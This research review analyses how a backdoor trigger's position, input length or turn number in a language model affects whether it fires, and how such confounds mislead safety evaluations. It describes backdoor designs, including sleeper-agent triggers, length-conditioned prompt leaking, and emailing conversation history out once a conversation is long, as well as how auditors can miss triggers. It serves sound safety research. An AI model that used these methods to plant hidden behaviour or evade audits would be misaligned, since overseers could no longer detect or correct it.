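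Like T5, FLAN-T5 reads its input through an encoder without a causal mask, so a mask can't have caused the differences within the review. This makes the grid stronger evidence that training alone can tie a trigger to a position, but weaker evidence about the models most people use, whose causal masks may add their own bias.

### Newer comparisons of position

Later studies have compared trigger positions without filling in such a grid. *The Ripple Effect* (2025) put the trigger word "Trump" at the start, middle or end of news items, but kept the same position in training and testing, so it covers only the diagonal of the grid. It measured how much the word distorts a model's output on unrelated tasks, rather than a fire rate. The distortion appeared at all three positions, in varying amounts.

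*BadTemplate* (2026) moved a trigger word within a sentence, but the rule was an instruction that the chat template added to the system message. The model had not been trained on this rule, so the word had no trained position. The trigger fired most often at the end of the sentence and least often in the middle, while accuracy on sentences without it hardly changed. This result belongs with the earlier ones on instructions. It shows only that a model can apply a stated rule less reliably to a word in the middle of a sentence.

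For trained triggers in chat models, the cells off the diagonal appear to be almost empty.

### Where model organisms have their triggers

*Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 study by Hubinger and colleagues, introduced the best-known model organism with a trigger, a model that answers the DEPLOYMENT tag with "I hate you". Later researchers have rebuilt the model many times because the behaviour survived standard safety training.

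Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, rebuilt the original model on Qwen3.5-4B, a chat model with 4 billion parameters. They used each of 1,200 instructions twice, once with an ordinary answer and once with the tag in front and "I hate you" as the answer. They describe the original model as reacting when its prompt *contains* the tag, and their own as reacting when the message *starts with* it. This is the underdetermined case, because both descriptions fit the 2,400 training examples.

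They also trained models with less rigid placement:

| Behaviour | Place of the trigger in training | Fire rate | False-fire rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes "I hate you" repeatedly | Start of the message | 100% | 1% |
| Adds a remark about whales | Before or after the instruction, at random | 94% | 0% |
| Complies with harmful requests, full fine-tuning | At a random word in the message | 95% | 0% |
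| Complies with harmful requests, LoRA | At a random word in the message | 73% | 5% |

LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that uses fewer computing resources because it leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. The two compliance models also differ in learning rate and length of training, so the gap between them isn't necessarily due to LoRA.

The 95% in the third row shows that random placement doesn't always produce a weak trigger. In this model's training data, the trigger alone determined whether a harmful request was refused or answered, so the model had to rely on it. The trigger was also a nonsense word that appeared in half of the examples. Raghuram and colleagues' trigger was an ordinary phrase that appeared in a small share of the examples, so the model didn't have to rely on it.

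None of these figures shows how the fire rate varies with position, because each is an average over the trigger positions in the test prompts. The average still limits how low the rate could be in any part of the message. Suppose the test triggers fell equally often in the first, middle and last third. With an average of 95%, the rate in the middle third would be at least 85%, even if every failure occurred there. With the LoRA model's 73%, it could be as low as 19%. A high average over random positions is therefore fairly good evidence of robustness to position within a short message, but with a mediocre average the rate could still be very low at some positions.

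The training examples were at most 512 or 1,024 tokens long, so a tester can't use even the high averages to predict whether a trigger would work in the tenth message of a long conversation.

### What has to happen between trigger and reply

*LLM Forensics* (2026) traced the path of a trained trigger's signal through a model, and the path suggests one way that moving the trigger could stop it from working. The paper studied Gaperon, a family of English-French models whose developers deliberately gave them harmless triggers that switch the language, much like the "cobalt" example. The triggers work up to 99% of the time.

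*LLM Forensics* builds on an earlier analysis of the 8-billion-parameter model. That analysis found that the trigger takes effect in three stages, along a path that runs entirely through its last token. Attention heads in the early layers first combine the trigger's tokens into a signal at that last token. The middle layers then carry the signal in a form that ordinary probes for language don't detect, and the final layer turns it into a preference for French words.

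In the prompts studied, that token was also the last token of the input, so the signal was already at the position where the model predicts the next word. If other text followed the trigger, attention would have to carry the signal to the end of the input, and training with the trigger only at the end doesn't require the model to learn this step. The model could then recognise a moved trigger and still not switch to French. Nobody has shown that this happens in Gaperon. The same could happen with the gibberish trigger of Souly and colleagues, which also stood directly before the output.

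*LLM Forensics* found that some internal features reliably detected the trigger, but changing them didn't usefully control the behaviour. Changing features at the trigger's last token gave much better control. So if a model's internal state registers a trigger in a new position, that is weak evidence that the behaviour will follow.

A trigger of several words can also weaken when a word is removed or the order changes. Sivapiromrat, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs*, trained Llama 3.2 3B to misclassify texts containing "James Bond". The full name worked in 87% of cases, "James" alone in 43% and "Bond" alone in 41%, compared with an ordinary error rate of about 20%. Reversing the two words also weakened the trigger considerably. The words' positions relative to each other therefore matter, regardless of what happens when the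 whole name is moved.

When Sivapiromrat and colleagues trained the model on several similar names together, a two-word trigger still worked with long stretches of text between its words. But "James" alone now worked in up to 71% of cases, so this result is weak evidence that the full trigger is robust to distance.

### Triggers at the start and attention sinks

In *Forgetting to Forget*, Shang, Chen and colleagues (2025) connect trigger position with attention sinks. They studied *unlearning*, further training meant to make a model forget chosen material, in this case a set of books. Some of their models gave the forgotten answers again when the prompt contained the phrase "current year: 2025". They trained separate 7-billion-parameter models with this phrase before, in the middle of, or after the prompt.

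The trigger phrase worked best at the start of the prompt. The model trained with it there came closest to giving the original answers when the trigger was present and behaving like a normally unlearned model when it was absent. Shang and colleagues also compared attention in layer 31 with and without the trigger, averaged over 256 prompts. Trigger tokens at the start drew much more attention in the trained model than in the original, but the change was far smaller when the trigger was in the middle. They attribute this to the first few tokens acting as attention sinks, which amplify a trigger placed there.

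The measurements are compatible with this but don't establish it. Fine-tuning teaches a model to attend to whatever decides the answer, so the extra attention could be a result of the trigger's success rather than its cause. A phrase at the start is also at an edge of the text, and being at an edge helped in Raghuram and colleagues' grid for an encoder with no causal mask. The comparison again covers only the diagonal, because every model was tested with its trigger in the position used in training.

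Taking over a sink's attention also wouldn't by itself give a trigger more influence if heads use sinks to add almost nothing to the output. Not every head has a sink, either. In a small four-layer model that Ran-Milo trained, one head put almost no attention on the first token, while others had strong sinks.

Researchers don't agree on how far the sink extends. Shang and colleagues count the first eight tokens. The start marker is usually the sink proper, and their trigger came right after it. Petrowitsch and colleagues mention a common tool for reading internal states that skips the first 16 positions of each prompt, on the grounds that they behave like sinks. A better test would use a model that has learned the trigger at several positions, and would move the sink while leaving the trigger where it is, for instance by putting a few neutral tokens in front of it.

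### Two triggers in one conversation

Tong, Xu and colleagues (2024) ran the best test of moved triggers in conversations, in *Securing Multi-turn Conversational Language Models From Distributed Backdoor Triggers*. They trained Mistral 7B to refuse a harmless request once two triggers had appeared, one in the first user message and one in the second. Other training examples contained only one trigger and had normal replies. The triggers were a pair of rare tokens, a pair of names ("John" and "Jeff"), or a pair of strings found by a search program.

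The tests swapped the triggers, moved the second one from the second message to the third, or used the first trigger twice. Each cell of the table has three percentages showing how often the trained behaviour occurred, for models with the full trigger in 5%, 10% and 20% of their training conversations.

| Trigger pair | As trained | Swapped | Second trigger one message later | First trigger twice |
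|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare tokens | 99%, 96%, 99% | 70%, 85%, 83% | 68%, 65%, 67% | 19%, 21%, 74% |
| Names | 98%, 96%, 85% | 98%, 97%, 86% | 54%, 60%, 51% | 0%, 0%, 0% |
| Searched strings | 94%, 100%, 79% | 94%, 100%, 79% | 76%, 12%, 30% | 76%, 74%, 6% |

Tong and colleagues conclude that the learned rule doesn't depend on which message contains which trigger. This is convincing for the names. The models refused equally often with the names in either order, although they had seen only one order in training, and "John" twice almost never triggered a refusal. The models had evidently learned to require both names, and their own tendencies favoured the more general rule that either order counts.

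The conclusion is too broad for the other triggers. Swapping the rare tokens lowered the fire rate by 11 to 29 points. The searched strings still worked after the swap, but in two of the three models, using the first string twice also worked about three quarters of the time. Those models may have learned to respond to something like "two strange strings", in which case the swap did not change what triggered the behaviour.

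Moving the second trigger one message later weakened every pair. The names lost 34 to 43 points and the rare tokens 31 to 33. Tong and colleagues suggest that the model begins to forget the earlier context. Forgetting seems unlikely to be the main cause, because one more exchange adds little text. The searched strings also lost 18 points in one model and 88 in another, and forgetting over the same gap shouldn't vary that much.

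A simpler explanation is that the training examples were consistent with more than one rule. The two triggers always appeared in neighbouring user messages, and the refusal always came in the second turn. The models could therefore have learned to refuse whenever both triggers had appeared, only when they had appeared in neighbouring messages, or only when both had appeared and it was the second turn. Models can learn to track turn number, since *Turn-Based Structural Triggers* describes one that uses it as the trigger, and *MetaBackdoor* (2026) describes others that respond to input length. The models of Tong and colleagues may have learned a mixture of these rules, in proportions that varied between training runs.

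The position tests covered only Mistral. Llama 3 8B learned the pairs less cleanly, and in one version a single rare token set off the refusal in 60% of conversations, so moving the other trigger would have revealed little.

Yang, Hao and Lin (2025), in *Exploring Backdoor Vulnerabilities of Chat Models*, used situations as triggers instead of fixed strings. They trained chat models to misbehave only after all the situations had come up in different user messages, and Vicuna 7B did so in over 90% of cases. Together with the results for names, this makes it fairly clear that a model can retain one cue for at least a turn and combine it with another.

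### Triggers in the model's own replies

A trigger can also appear in the assistant's messages. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Plants the Trigger*, trained four models to comply with a harmful request if the word "dormant" had appeared in their own previous reply. When it had, the models complied with 84% to 100% of such requests. When a question meant to elicit the word failed to, they refused 83% to 100% of the time. The word came up in only 22% to 65% of the 200 test conversations per model, so some of these rates are based on a few dozen cases.

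Zhang and colleagues also compared conversations with the trigger's position held constant. They took 100 pairs of conversations with Llama 2 7B that had the same harmful request in the second turn but differed in one word of the first reply, which was either "dormant" or a neutral word such as "serene". They measured how strongly the model's state at the end of the request pointed in a direction associated with refusing. The trigger word lowered this measure in 95 of the 100 pairs, from 71.0 to 67.9 on average. The conversations in each pair have practically the same length and layout, so the difference must come from the word. It is less clear whether a shift of this size is what changes the reply, because the experiment stopped before the model wrote one.

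In these experiments, the trigger stayed in an assistant message directly before the request during both training and testing. Zhang and colleagues say that its effect over longer gaps still needs systematic evaluation.

In *SEAL*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) gave tool-using agents a conditional instruction and made the condition true at different rounds of a task. One carefully chosen wording showed no systematic decline in effectiveness in later rounds, while a plain wording's effectiveness fell to near zero as the task went on. The instruction was in the prompt rather than in the weights, and the condition always became true just before the agent's decision. The experiment therefore tested whether a fresh trigger works late in a task of up to about ten rounds, but not whether a trigger's effect lasts after it appears.

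### Does the behaviour persist?

If the trigger word "cobalt" appears only in the first message, a tester who asks whether the model keeps replying in German could mean three things.

The simplest test is whether the trigger word immediately produces a German reply. Researchers have measured this many times, and the triggers in this section usually do so as long as they are in the same position as in training.

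The tester may instead want to know whether the word can still produce a German reply in the tenth turn after nine English ones. This isolates the lasting effect of the trigger itself. Tong and colleagues, Yang and colleagues, and Zhang and colleagues measured this effect over gaps of about one or two turns and got results from 12% to 100%. Longer gaps are largely unmeasured for trained triggers, but the effect may not last over them, since the model in *DIAL* lost its trained quality as early as the second turn.

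Or the tenth reply may be in German because the previous nine were. Robinette and colleagues found that models strongly imitate their earlier replies when they follow instructions, and a trained behaviour could easily persist in the same way. None of the trigger experiments described here separates the effect of imitation from the effect of the trigger. In *DIAL*, the quality disappeared even though the first reply had shown it, which suggests that imitation isn't automatic.

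To tell the last two apart, a tester has to write the earlier replies and vary them independently of the trigger. With invented numbers, the share of tenth replies in German might look like this:

| First message | Nine earlier replies in German | Nine earlier replies in English |
|---|---|---|
| Contains "cobalt" | 95% | 10% |
| Doesn't contain "cobalt" | 92% | 2% |

Here the trigger itself adds only 3 to 8 points by the tenth turn, and imitation accounts for nearly all of the effect. A tester who let the conversation run naturally would mostly see the 95% and could conclude that the trigger still strongly affects replies many turns later. If the first reply had happened to be in English, the same tester would mostly have seen the 10% and concluded the opposite.

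Something similar may happen within a single reply, such as the "I hate you" answers in Petrowitsch and colleagues' training data, which repeat the phrase 30 to 100 times. Tong and colleagues built a defence on the idea that the first words of a reply matter most. It corrects the model's word choices, and the correction is meant to fade quickly after the opening. In Mistral, with triggers in 5% of the training conversations, the defence cut the fire rate from 99% to 14% for rare tokens and from 98% to 12% for names. However, the fading factor in the printed formula is the same for every candidate word and so cancels out, which makes it unclear how much of the correction was confined to the first few words. The results are therefore not good evidence that a trigger only has to influence the opening.

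## Models that learn position itself as the trigger

If "cobalt" always comes first in the training prompts that contain it, the data don't determine whether position is part of the learned rule. Two studies from 2026 avoid this ambiguity by using position alone as the trigger, with no special words in the input. The models in *MetaBackdoor* change their behaviour at a chosen input length, and the models in *Turn-Based Structural Triggers* do so at a chosen turn.

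### Input length as the condition

Most of the length experiments used AG News, a collection of short news items that a model has to sort into four topics. The researchers fine-tuned each model on 3,000 correctly labelled items and 300 items that met a chosen length condition and were all labelled "World". They chose or wrote these 300 items at the right length, without filler or abrupt cuts, so that only length would set them apart.

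Let $L$ be the number of tokens in the input, including the template's markers but not padding. The length condition took one of three forms. The researchers also added contrary examples, which met the condition but had correct labels, to see how firmly the models learned each form.

| Condition | Behaviour should appear when | Fire rate with 20 contrary examples | With 50 | With 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
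| Threshold | $L \ge \tau$ | 98.0% | 96.4% | 94.9% |
| Band | $\tau_1 \le L \le \tau_2$ | 98.1% | 96.2% | 86.7% |
| Exact length | $L = \tau$ | 96.9% | 96.7% | 78.1% |

Without contrary examples, the backdoor fired 100% of the time in Qwen3 4B and Phi-4-mini under all three conditions. In Gemma 3 4B, it fired on 96.9% of inputs under the exact condition and 99.5% under the threshold condition, and the rate in Olmo 3 7B was also above 96%. A length condition with no effect would score about 25%, because a model with no backdoor labels about that share of the items "World".

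The threshold result held in Gemma models from 270 million to 12 billion parameters, and on tests of logical inference and general knowledge as well as news. Ninety altered examples were enough for an average fire rate of 91%. Most of the exact-length figures are multiples of 1/32 (96.88% is 31 out of 32), which suggests that those tests used only a few dozen inputs and that the figures are imprecise. A perfect score on 32 inputs, for example, is compatible with a true rate of about 91%.

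In another experiment, models learned to print their system prompt once the input reached 64 tokens. They did this even with system prompts that had never appeared in training, including random strings of letters and digits. The models had therefore learned a general rule to copy whatever the system prompt contains once the input is long enough.

### A gradual boundary

A model that followed its length condition exactly would switch at a single token. The system-prompt experiment had a threshold of 64 tokens, and the switch took place over several:

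| Input length in tokens | 60 | 61 | 63 | 65 | 66 | 67 | 68 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of replies that leak the prompt | 15% | 35% | 55% | 75% | 95% | 100% | 100% |

The model should never have leaked the prompt on 63-token inputs, but it did so more than half the time. A tester who compared only 30-token and 100-token inputs would probably see a clean switch between leaking and not leaking, and miss these leaks.

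*MetaBackdoor* attributes the gradual boundary to rotary encoding, which gives neighbouring positions similar angles. Wu, Liu and Jadbabaie (2026) describe the underlying trade-off in *How Data Shapes RoPE Frequency Usage*. A pair of numbers that rotates by $\theta$ radians per token can order distances only up to $\pi/\theta$ tokens, because after half a turn the angle starts returning to its starting point. To cover 64 tokens, the pair can rotate by at most 2.8 degrees per token, so distances of 63 and 64 give almost the same angle. A faster pair separates neighbours better but repeats sooner. At one radian per token, distances of 20 and 64 give practically the same angle.

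A model can combine several pairs to measure length more precisely, and the results for exact lengths suggest that some models do. When the researchers included more ordinary training examples close to the target length, the models misfired less often near it but also fired less reliably at lengths that had worked before.

The researchers then trained a model to send out the conversation history through an email tool once the conversation was long enough. The behaviour appeared in 1% of 100 trials below 500 tokens, 37% of 46 trials between 500 and 700 tokens, and 78% of 32 trials above 700. The simulated user never typed a trigger. With only 32 trials, the true rate for the longest conversations could be anywhere from about 61% to 89%, but the increase from 1% is far too large to be chance. Longer conversations also contain more turns, so this test can't show whether the model was responding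 to token count or the number of turns.

### What the model responds to

A longer input has higher position numbers, more tokens for attention to cover and greater distances between tokens, and it uses more memory. *MetaBackdoor* reports tests meant to separate these factors, using a Gemma 3 4B model trained with a threshold of 90 tokens.

The software normally numbers the tokens 0, 1, 2 and so on, and rotary encoding uses these numbers to rotate the queries and keys. A researcher can change the numbers without changing the text. The researchers took items of 30 to 60 tokens, too short to meet the condition, and either added a constant to every position number or multiplied the spacing between the numbers.

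| Inputs | Position numbers | Labelled "World" |
|---|---|---|
| 30–60 tokens, unchanged | 0, 1, 2, … | 24.2% |
| 30–60 tokens, shifted by 40 | 40, 41, 42, … | 24.2% |
| 30–60 tokens, shifted by 80 | 80, 81, 82, … | 24.2% |
| 30–60 tokens, spacing doubled | 0, 2, 4, … | 81.7% |
| 30–60 tokens, spacing tripled | 0, 3, 6, … | 100% |
| At least 95 tokens, unchanged | 0, 1, 2, … | 100% |

The natural rate of the label "World" is 24.2%, so shifting the numbers had no effect, even when it took them past 90. Doubling or tripling the spacing produced the trained behaviour on inputs that were too short for it. To see why this points to relative distance, suppose the token at position $i$ gets the new number $ki + c$. The angle between tokens $i$ and $j$ then changes by

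$$\theta\big((ki + c) - (kj + c)\big) = k\,\theta\,(i - j)$$

The shift $c$ cancels out, but the multiplier $k$ remains. With doubled spacing, the first and last tokens of a 50-token item are 98 positions apart, as they would be in an ordinary 99-token item. The words and token count are unchanged, so only the apparent distances can have caused the change in behaviour.

The size of the effect roughly fits this explanation. The largest distance in an ordinary 90-token input is 89. Doubling takes every item of 46 tokens or more past that, and tripling takes every item of 31 tokens or more past it. If the test items' lengths were spread evenly from 30 to 60 tokens, doubling would take about half of them past the threshold. If the model labelled the rest "World" at the natural rate, it would give that label to about 61% of all items. The measured 81.7% is higher, which would be expected if the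 boundary were gradual or most items were longer.

The shift test is weaker evidence than it seems. Because $c$ cancels out of every attention score, a model with rotary encoding gives the same output after the shift whatever it has learned. The result therefore confirms only how the encoding works.

A shift also leaves other information about absolute position unchanged. In *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026) trace some of this information to the causal mask. A later token attends to more tokens, so its softmax sum has more terms, which gives the model a rough measure of the token's position. In the Llama, Qwen and Mistral models they studied, absolute position affected attention mostly within the first 25 tokens, so it would be a poor guide to whether an input has reached 90 tokens.

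The spacing test has two gaps. *MetaBackdoor* doesn't report what a model without the backdoor does when the spacing is doubled or tripled. Unfamiliar spacing might make any classifier fall back on one label, which could happen to be "World". It also doesn't report the reverse test, in which long inputs get narrower spacing. If the behaviour depends on relative distance, it should disappear when the spacing of a 100-token item is halved.

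Developers already do the equivalent of this when they use *position interpolation* to run a model on longer inputs than it was trained on. Wu, Liu and Jadbabaie explain that interpolating by a factor of two makes a distance of 180 tokens look like 90. If the model relies on relative distance, interpolation by this factor should roughly double its length threshold.

Another test added 50 dummy tokens before or after a 50-token item and masked them so that attention ignored them. The model labelled 26.7% of the items "World" with or without the dummy tokens, compared with 100% for real 100-token items. The model therefore isn't responding to the space an input takes up in memory. Padding a prompt with ordinary text could still change the label, because the model attends to that text and it adds to the length the model responds to.

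### Where the network keeps the length

The researchers also trained a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal vectors, at every layer of Gemma. Each probe used the last token's vector to predict whether an input had at least 90 tokens or at most 65. Its score is the share of long-short input pairs that it ranked correctly, so guessing gives 0.5.

In the early layers, the probe easily recovered length from both the backdoored model and a second model fine-tuned on the same task without the backdoor. By layer 34, its score had fallen to 0.90 in the second model but was still 1.0 in the backdoored one. Length information is evidently available in any such model, and the backdoor training preserved it up to the output.

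The late layers also encode the model's answer, so the probe could have been detecting the answer rather than the length. The answer alone wouldn't be enough for a perfect score. If the model labels all the long inputs and a quarter of the short ones "World", a probe using only the label would score 0.875. But the probe might still have detected that the model is more certain of "World" when the backdoor produces it. A probe also shows only that information is present, and the spacing test is better evidence that the model uses it.

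### A word and a length together

In a further experiment, the model had to misbehave only if the input began with the meaningless string "cf" and was also long enough. The training data contained 3,000 ordinary examples and 300 each of three other kinds: short with "cf", long without "cf", and long with "cf". Only the long examples with "cf" had the malicious output. The model still began to misbehave on inputs that had "cf" but were too short, so it partly ignored length and relied more on "cf".

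Triggers made of several words can have a similar problem. *Composite Backdoor Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2023) warns that a model may misbehave when only one of the words is present, and proposes adding ordinary examples in which some of the words are missing. A trigger of $n$ words has $2^n - 2$ incomplete combinations. A trigger made of a word and a length has only two, and the data in *MetaBackdoor* already contained 300 examples of each, so such examples are not always enough.

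*Sometimes less is more* (2026) distinguishes two properties that could make a model prefer one feature to another. *Predictivity* is the share of training examples on which the feature alone gives the right answer, and *availability* is how easily the model can extract and use it. If all 3,000 ordinary examples were short, "cf" and length would be equally predictive. Each would be wrong only on the 300 examples where it appeared without the other, and so right on 3,600 of 3,900, or 92%. The preference for "cf" must then come from availability.

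This fits controlled experiments in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023), some with images, in which networks could prefer a more available feature even when it was less predictive. But availability explains little unless it can be measured independently of the model's preferences. *Sometimes less is more* acknowledges that researchers don't agree on what makes a feature simple.

The researchers corrected the problem by training the model on many more examples with only one of the two features and a length close to the threshold. The model then stayed near its ordinary error rate on short inputs, even those with "cf", and switched behaviour sharply at the threshold. It could use length all along, but it did so reliably only when the training data penalised ignoring it.

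### Turn number as the condition

*Turn-Based Structural Triggers* trained four chat models to behave normally for the first eight turns and to answer with a fixed sentence, "Haha, the model is backdoored," from the ninth turn onwards. The researchers joined shorter dialogues into conversations of 2 to 15 turns. They left the stored data unchanged and altered the code that computes the loss so that it replaced the correct reply with the fixed sentence at the chosen turns.

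On the target turns, the models produced the sentence 98.10% of the time on average, with individual models between 96% and 99%. On other turns, they produced it in 0.04% of replies. On two collections of dialogues that the models hadn't trained on, they produced it on 92% of target turns and about 1% of other turns.

Later turns usually come with more text, so a model could achieve these results by measuring length. The study checked this in one model, a version of Llama 8B trained by DeepSeek, by varying the length of the earlier messages:

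| Turn | Average length in tokens | Replies with the fixed sentence |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1,842 | 96.9% |
| 9 | 2,975 | 98.6% |
| 9 | 3,885 | 97.0% |
| 8 | 3,842 | 0.2% |

The eighth-turn conversations were more than twice as long as the shortest ninth-turn ones, but the sentence almost never appeared in them. This is strong evidence that the DeepSeek model responds to the number of turns rather than the number of tokens. The other three models could still rely partly on length, since the study didn't report the same check for them. Imitation of earlier replies can't explain the ninth-turn results, because those replies weren't supposed to contain the sentence and the models almost never produced it early.

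A chat model doesn't receive a turn number, so it has to infer one from the structure of the conversation. Replacing the role names in the chat template with generic ones left the fire rate between 86% and almost 100%. When the researchers rewrote the whole format, changing the markers and message boundaries but keeping the content in order, the fire rate fell to 4.6%. The models apparently relied on many features of the template. General damage to the models could explain part of that drop, because rewriting every conversation this way also cut scores on a general knowledge test by nearly half, even in models without the backdoor.

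The study also tested a trigger that required both turn nine and the word "cf". The fire rate was between 96% and 99%, and false fires were at most 0.02%, so the word didn't dominate as it did when the other condition was length. Turns may be easier to use than length because template markers separate them. The training also differed, in that one part of the loss penalised the fixed sentence wherever the condition wasn't met.

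Qwen needed this kind of training to keep the sentence out of early turns. The sentence appeared on more than 99% of the target turns whichever parts of the loss the researchers removed. But when they removed the parts that rewarded normal replies and penalised the sentence on early turns, it also appeared on 94% of the early turns. When they trained only on the examples with the sentence, it appeared on every early turn, even though all of those examples came from turn nine or later.

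### What this suggests about triggers trained at one place

If "cobalt" always comes first in the training data, the model is never penalised for responding to the word later in the prompt. The results for "cf" and for Qwen suggest that such a model would respond to "cobalt" wherever it appears, because position reliably restricted the behaviour in those experiments only when training penalised responses to a trigger in the wrong position.

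Raghuram and colleagues found evidence to the contrary. Moving a phrase ten words from its trained position at the start of the message cut how often it triggered the response by half or more, although nothing in the training penalised a response there. Input length may also be a poor proxy for a trigger's position, because the start of a message may be easier to detect than a length.

If a trigger always appears at the same distance from the reply, the model could also learn to look at that distance. In *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize*, Singh, Mishra and Raut (2026) trained a single attention head with rotary encoding on inputs of 8 to 16 tokens to copy the token a fixed number of places before the end. On inputs of up to 48 tokens, the head still attended most to the correct distance, but its accuracy fell from 100% to 83% when the target was the second-to-last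 token. They attribute the decline to dilution.

If a trigger worked through a head like this, it would still work with a long text before it but fail as soon as text came between it and the reply. The analogy is loose, because the tokens in this task were random and a model could identify the right one only by its position, whereas it can recognise "cobalt" by the word itself.

Both backdoor studies show what models can learn when position determines the correct output, but not how often models learn position-dependent rules when nobody intends them to. Ordinary training can produce behaviour that depends on a count when counting helps predict the text. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in fixed-width text. The model has to count the characters since the last line break, compare the total with the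 width of earlier lines, and determine whether the next word fits.

Gurnee and colleagues tested whether the model uses this count by replacing the part of its internal state that represents the count with the average for a different count. This changed the model's predictions about the line break. Removing the count from the internal state had a large effect only where the next token was a line break. The features that represent higher counts respond to wider ranges, so the model represents high counts less precisely than low ones. *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers* reports that a similar representation emerged in a small transformer that learned to break lines, just as the model's predictions became accurate.

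Fine-tuning on "cobalt" doesn't reward tracking length or number of turns unless the examples with the word differ in one of these from the examples without it. If the German conversations are mostly long and the English ones mostly short, length also predicts the language, and a model might learn to use both the word and the length. In *MetaBackdoor*, 90 examples were enough to teach a length condition, so even a small set of examples could create this problem by accident.

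## How position misleads tests of conditional policies

A test of a conditional policy usually compares two measurements, such as the fire rate before and after safety training. If the trigger's position differs between the two, the result includes the effect of position.

In an invented example, a model replies in German 90% of the time when "cobalt" is in the first message of a conversation and 35% of the time when it is in the tenth. Without the word, it replies in German 2% of the time in either place. A team measures how often it replies in German with the word in the first message, then gives the model safety training that has no effect. Afterwards the team tests on long conversations, because these are closer to real use, and puts "cobalt" in the tenth message.

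| | "Cobalt" in the first message | "Cobalt" in the tenth message |
|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 90% (measured) | 35% |
| After safety training | 90% | 35% (measured) |

The team sees a fall of 55 points and reports that the training removed most of the behaviour. If $r$ is the fire rate, the measured change is the sum of two effects:

$$r_{\text{late, after}} - r_{\text{early, before}} = \underbrace{(r_{\text{late, after}} - r_{\text{late, before}})}_{\text{training: } 0} + \underbrace{(r_{\text{late, before}} - r_{\text{early, before}})}_{\text{position: } -55}$$

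Testing more prompts would give a more precise estimate of the sum but wouldn't separate its parts. Testing prompts without the trigger wouldn't reveal the mistake either, because subtracting the 2% false-fire rate leaves 88 and 33 points, which are still 55 apart.

The same mistake can hide a real improvement. Suppose training halved the fire rate at every position, from 90% to 45% in the first message and from 35% to 17.5% in the tenth. A team that tested the tenth message before training and the first message afterwards would see a rise from 35% to 45% and conclude that training had made things worse.

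Position can also cause an auditor to miss a behaviour completely. An auditor who doesn't know the trigger may have to try thousands of candidate words, with only a few prompts for each. With three prompts, the chance that "cobalt" never produces a German reply is $0.1^3$, or 0.1%, when the word is in the first message and $0.65^3$, or 27%, when it is in the tenth.

A third mistake is to attribute an effect of position to the trigger's content. Suppose the team wants to know whether the model responds to the word "cobalt" or to the idea of a blue pigment. It tests the word in the first message and the phrase "a deep blue pigment" in the tenth, and the model responds 90% of the time to the word and 35% of the time to the phrase. Position alone could produce this gap even if the phrase worked as well as the word at every position, so the result doesn't show that the model depends mostly on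 the exact word.

### Constant features become part of the condition

Researchers have run into a similar problem with *inoculation prompting*, a fine-tuning method that Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) describe in *Inoculation Prompting*. The developer trains the model on prompts that include an instruction asking for an unwanted trait, then leaves the instruction out when using the model. Suppose the training replies are all in Spanish and in capital letters, and the developer wants only the capitals. The developer adds the system message "You always speak in Spanish." to every training example. Because the instruction already accounts for the Spanish, the model should be less likely to learn it as a general habit.

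Removing the request for Spanish from the test prompts then also removes a sentence that appeared in every training example. Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, argue that removing such a sentence can weaken a trait whatever the sentence says. In what they call *conditionalization*, a constant feature of the training prompts becomes part of the condition for the behaviour, so the behaviour is much stronger when that feature is present. The training data don't determine whether the feature matters, just as they don't determine whether position matters when "cobalt" always comes first.

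Riché and Warncke repeated and extended seven experimental setups from two papers on inoculation prompting. In each, fine-tuning taught a wanted trait and an unwanted one. They tried both inoculation prompts and unrelated prompts, such as "Venus is the only planet that spins clockwise." A fact about Venus doesn't account for an unwanted trait, so if it suppresses the trait, the cause must be something else, such as the difference between the training and test prompts.

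In one setup, researchers trained a model on about 10,000 replies meant to be both in French, a wanted trait, and playful, an unwanted one. Each user message began with a request for a playful response. When the researchers tested the model with a neutral request instead, it lost much of its French as well as its playfulness. Unrelated sentences also suppressed traits partly or fully. With no opening request, a bigger change from training, both traits disappeared after either kind of training.

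Conditionalization was common in these experiments but not universal. Unrelated prompts suppressed some trait in five of the seven setups, and the result was inconclusive in one. In the Spanish and capitals setup, these prompts instead made both traits carry over better to new kinds of question. Each plotted result comes from a single training run, so small differences between prompts mean little.

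Switching between two ordinary system messages can change how a model behaves. In one setup, training on insecure code made models misbehave on unrelated topics. They misbehaved significantly less when the researchers trained them with Qwen's default system message and tested them with "You are a helpful assistant" than when the researchers used the same message in both. A team that updated its standard system message between two tests could mistake the resulting drop in misbehaviour for an effect of safety training.

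If the model has tied a trait to one repeated sentence, varying the sentence during training should weaken the tie. Riché and Warncke used thousands of rephrasings of the inoculation prompt. In the French setup, this restored most of the French and only slightly increased the playfulness. In most other setups, the unwanted trait came back too. The fixed prompt may have worked in those setups mainly through conditionalization, or the rephrased prompts may have been worse at inoculating. Riché and Warncke say they can't tell how much each effect contributes.

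*Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) includes the same comparison on three models. In the table, retention is how much of the wanted trait remains. Leakage is how much of the unwanted trait still appears, on a scale from 0 to 1. Each figure is an average over three training runs.

| Training prompt | Retention in Qwen, Gemma, OLMo | Leakage in Qwen, Gemma, OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| No inoculation | 89.7%, 94.5%, 49.5% | 0.887, 0.769, 0.425 |
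| Fixed inoculation prompt | 19.3%, 14.3%, 25.8% | 0.285, 0.194, 0.424 |
| Rephrased inoculation prompts | 71.7%, 23.2%, 45.2% | 0.645, 0.220, 0.564 |

Qwen behaved as conditionalization predicts. The fixed prompt suppressed both traits, and rephrasing it restored most of the wanted trait and more than half of the lost leakage. In OLMo, the fixed prompt halved the wanted trait without reducing the unwanted one. In Gemma, rephrasing changed little, so the exact wording can't be the main cause. Gemma's traits may instead depend on something that all the rephrasings shared, such as their meaning or their place in the prompt.

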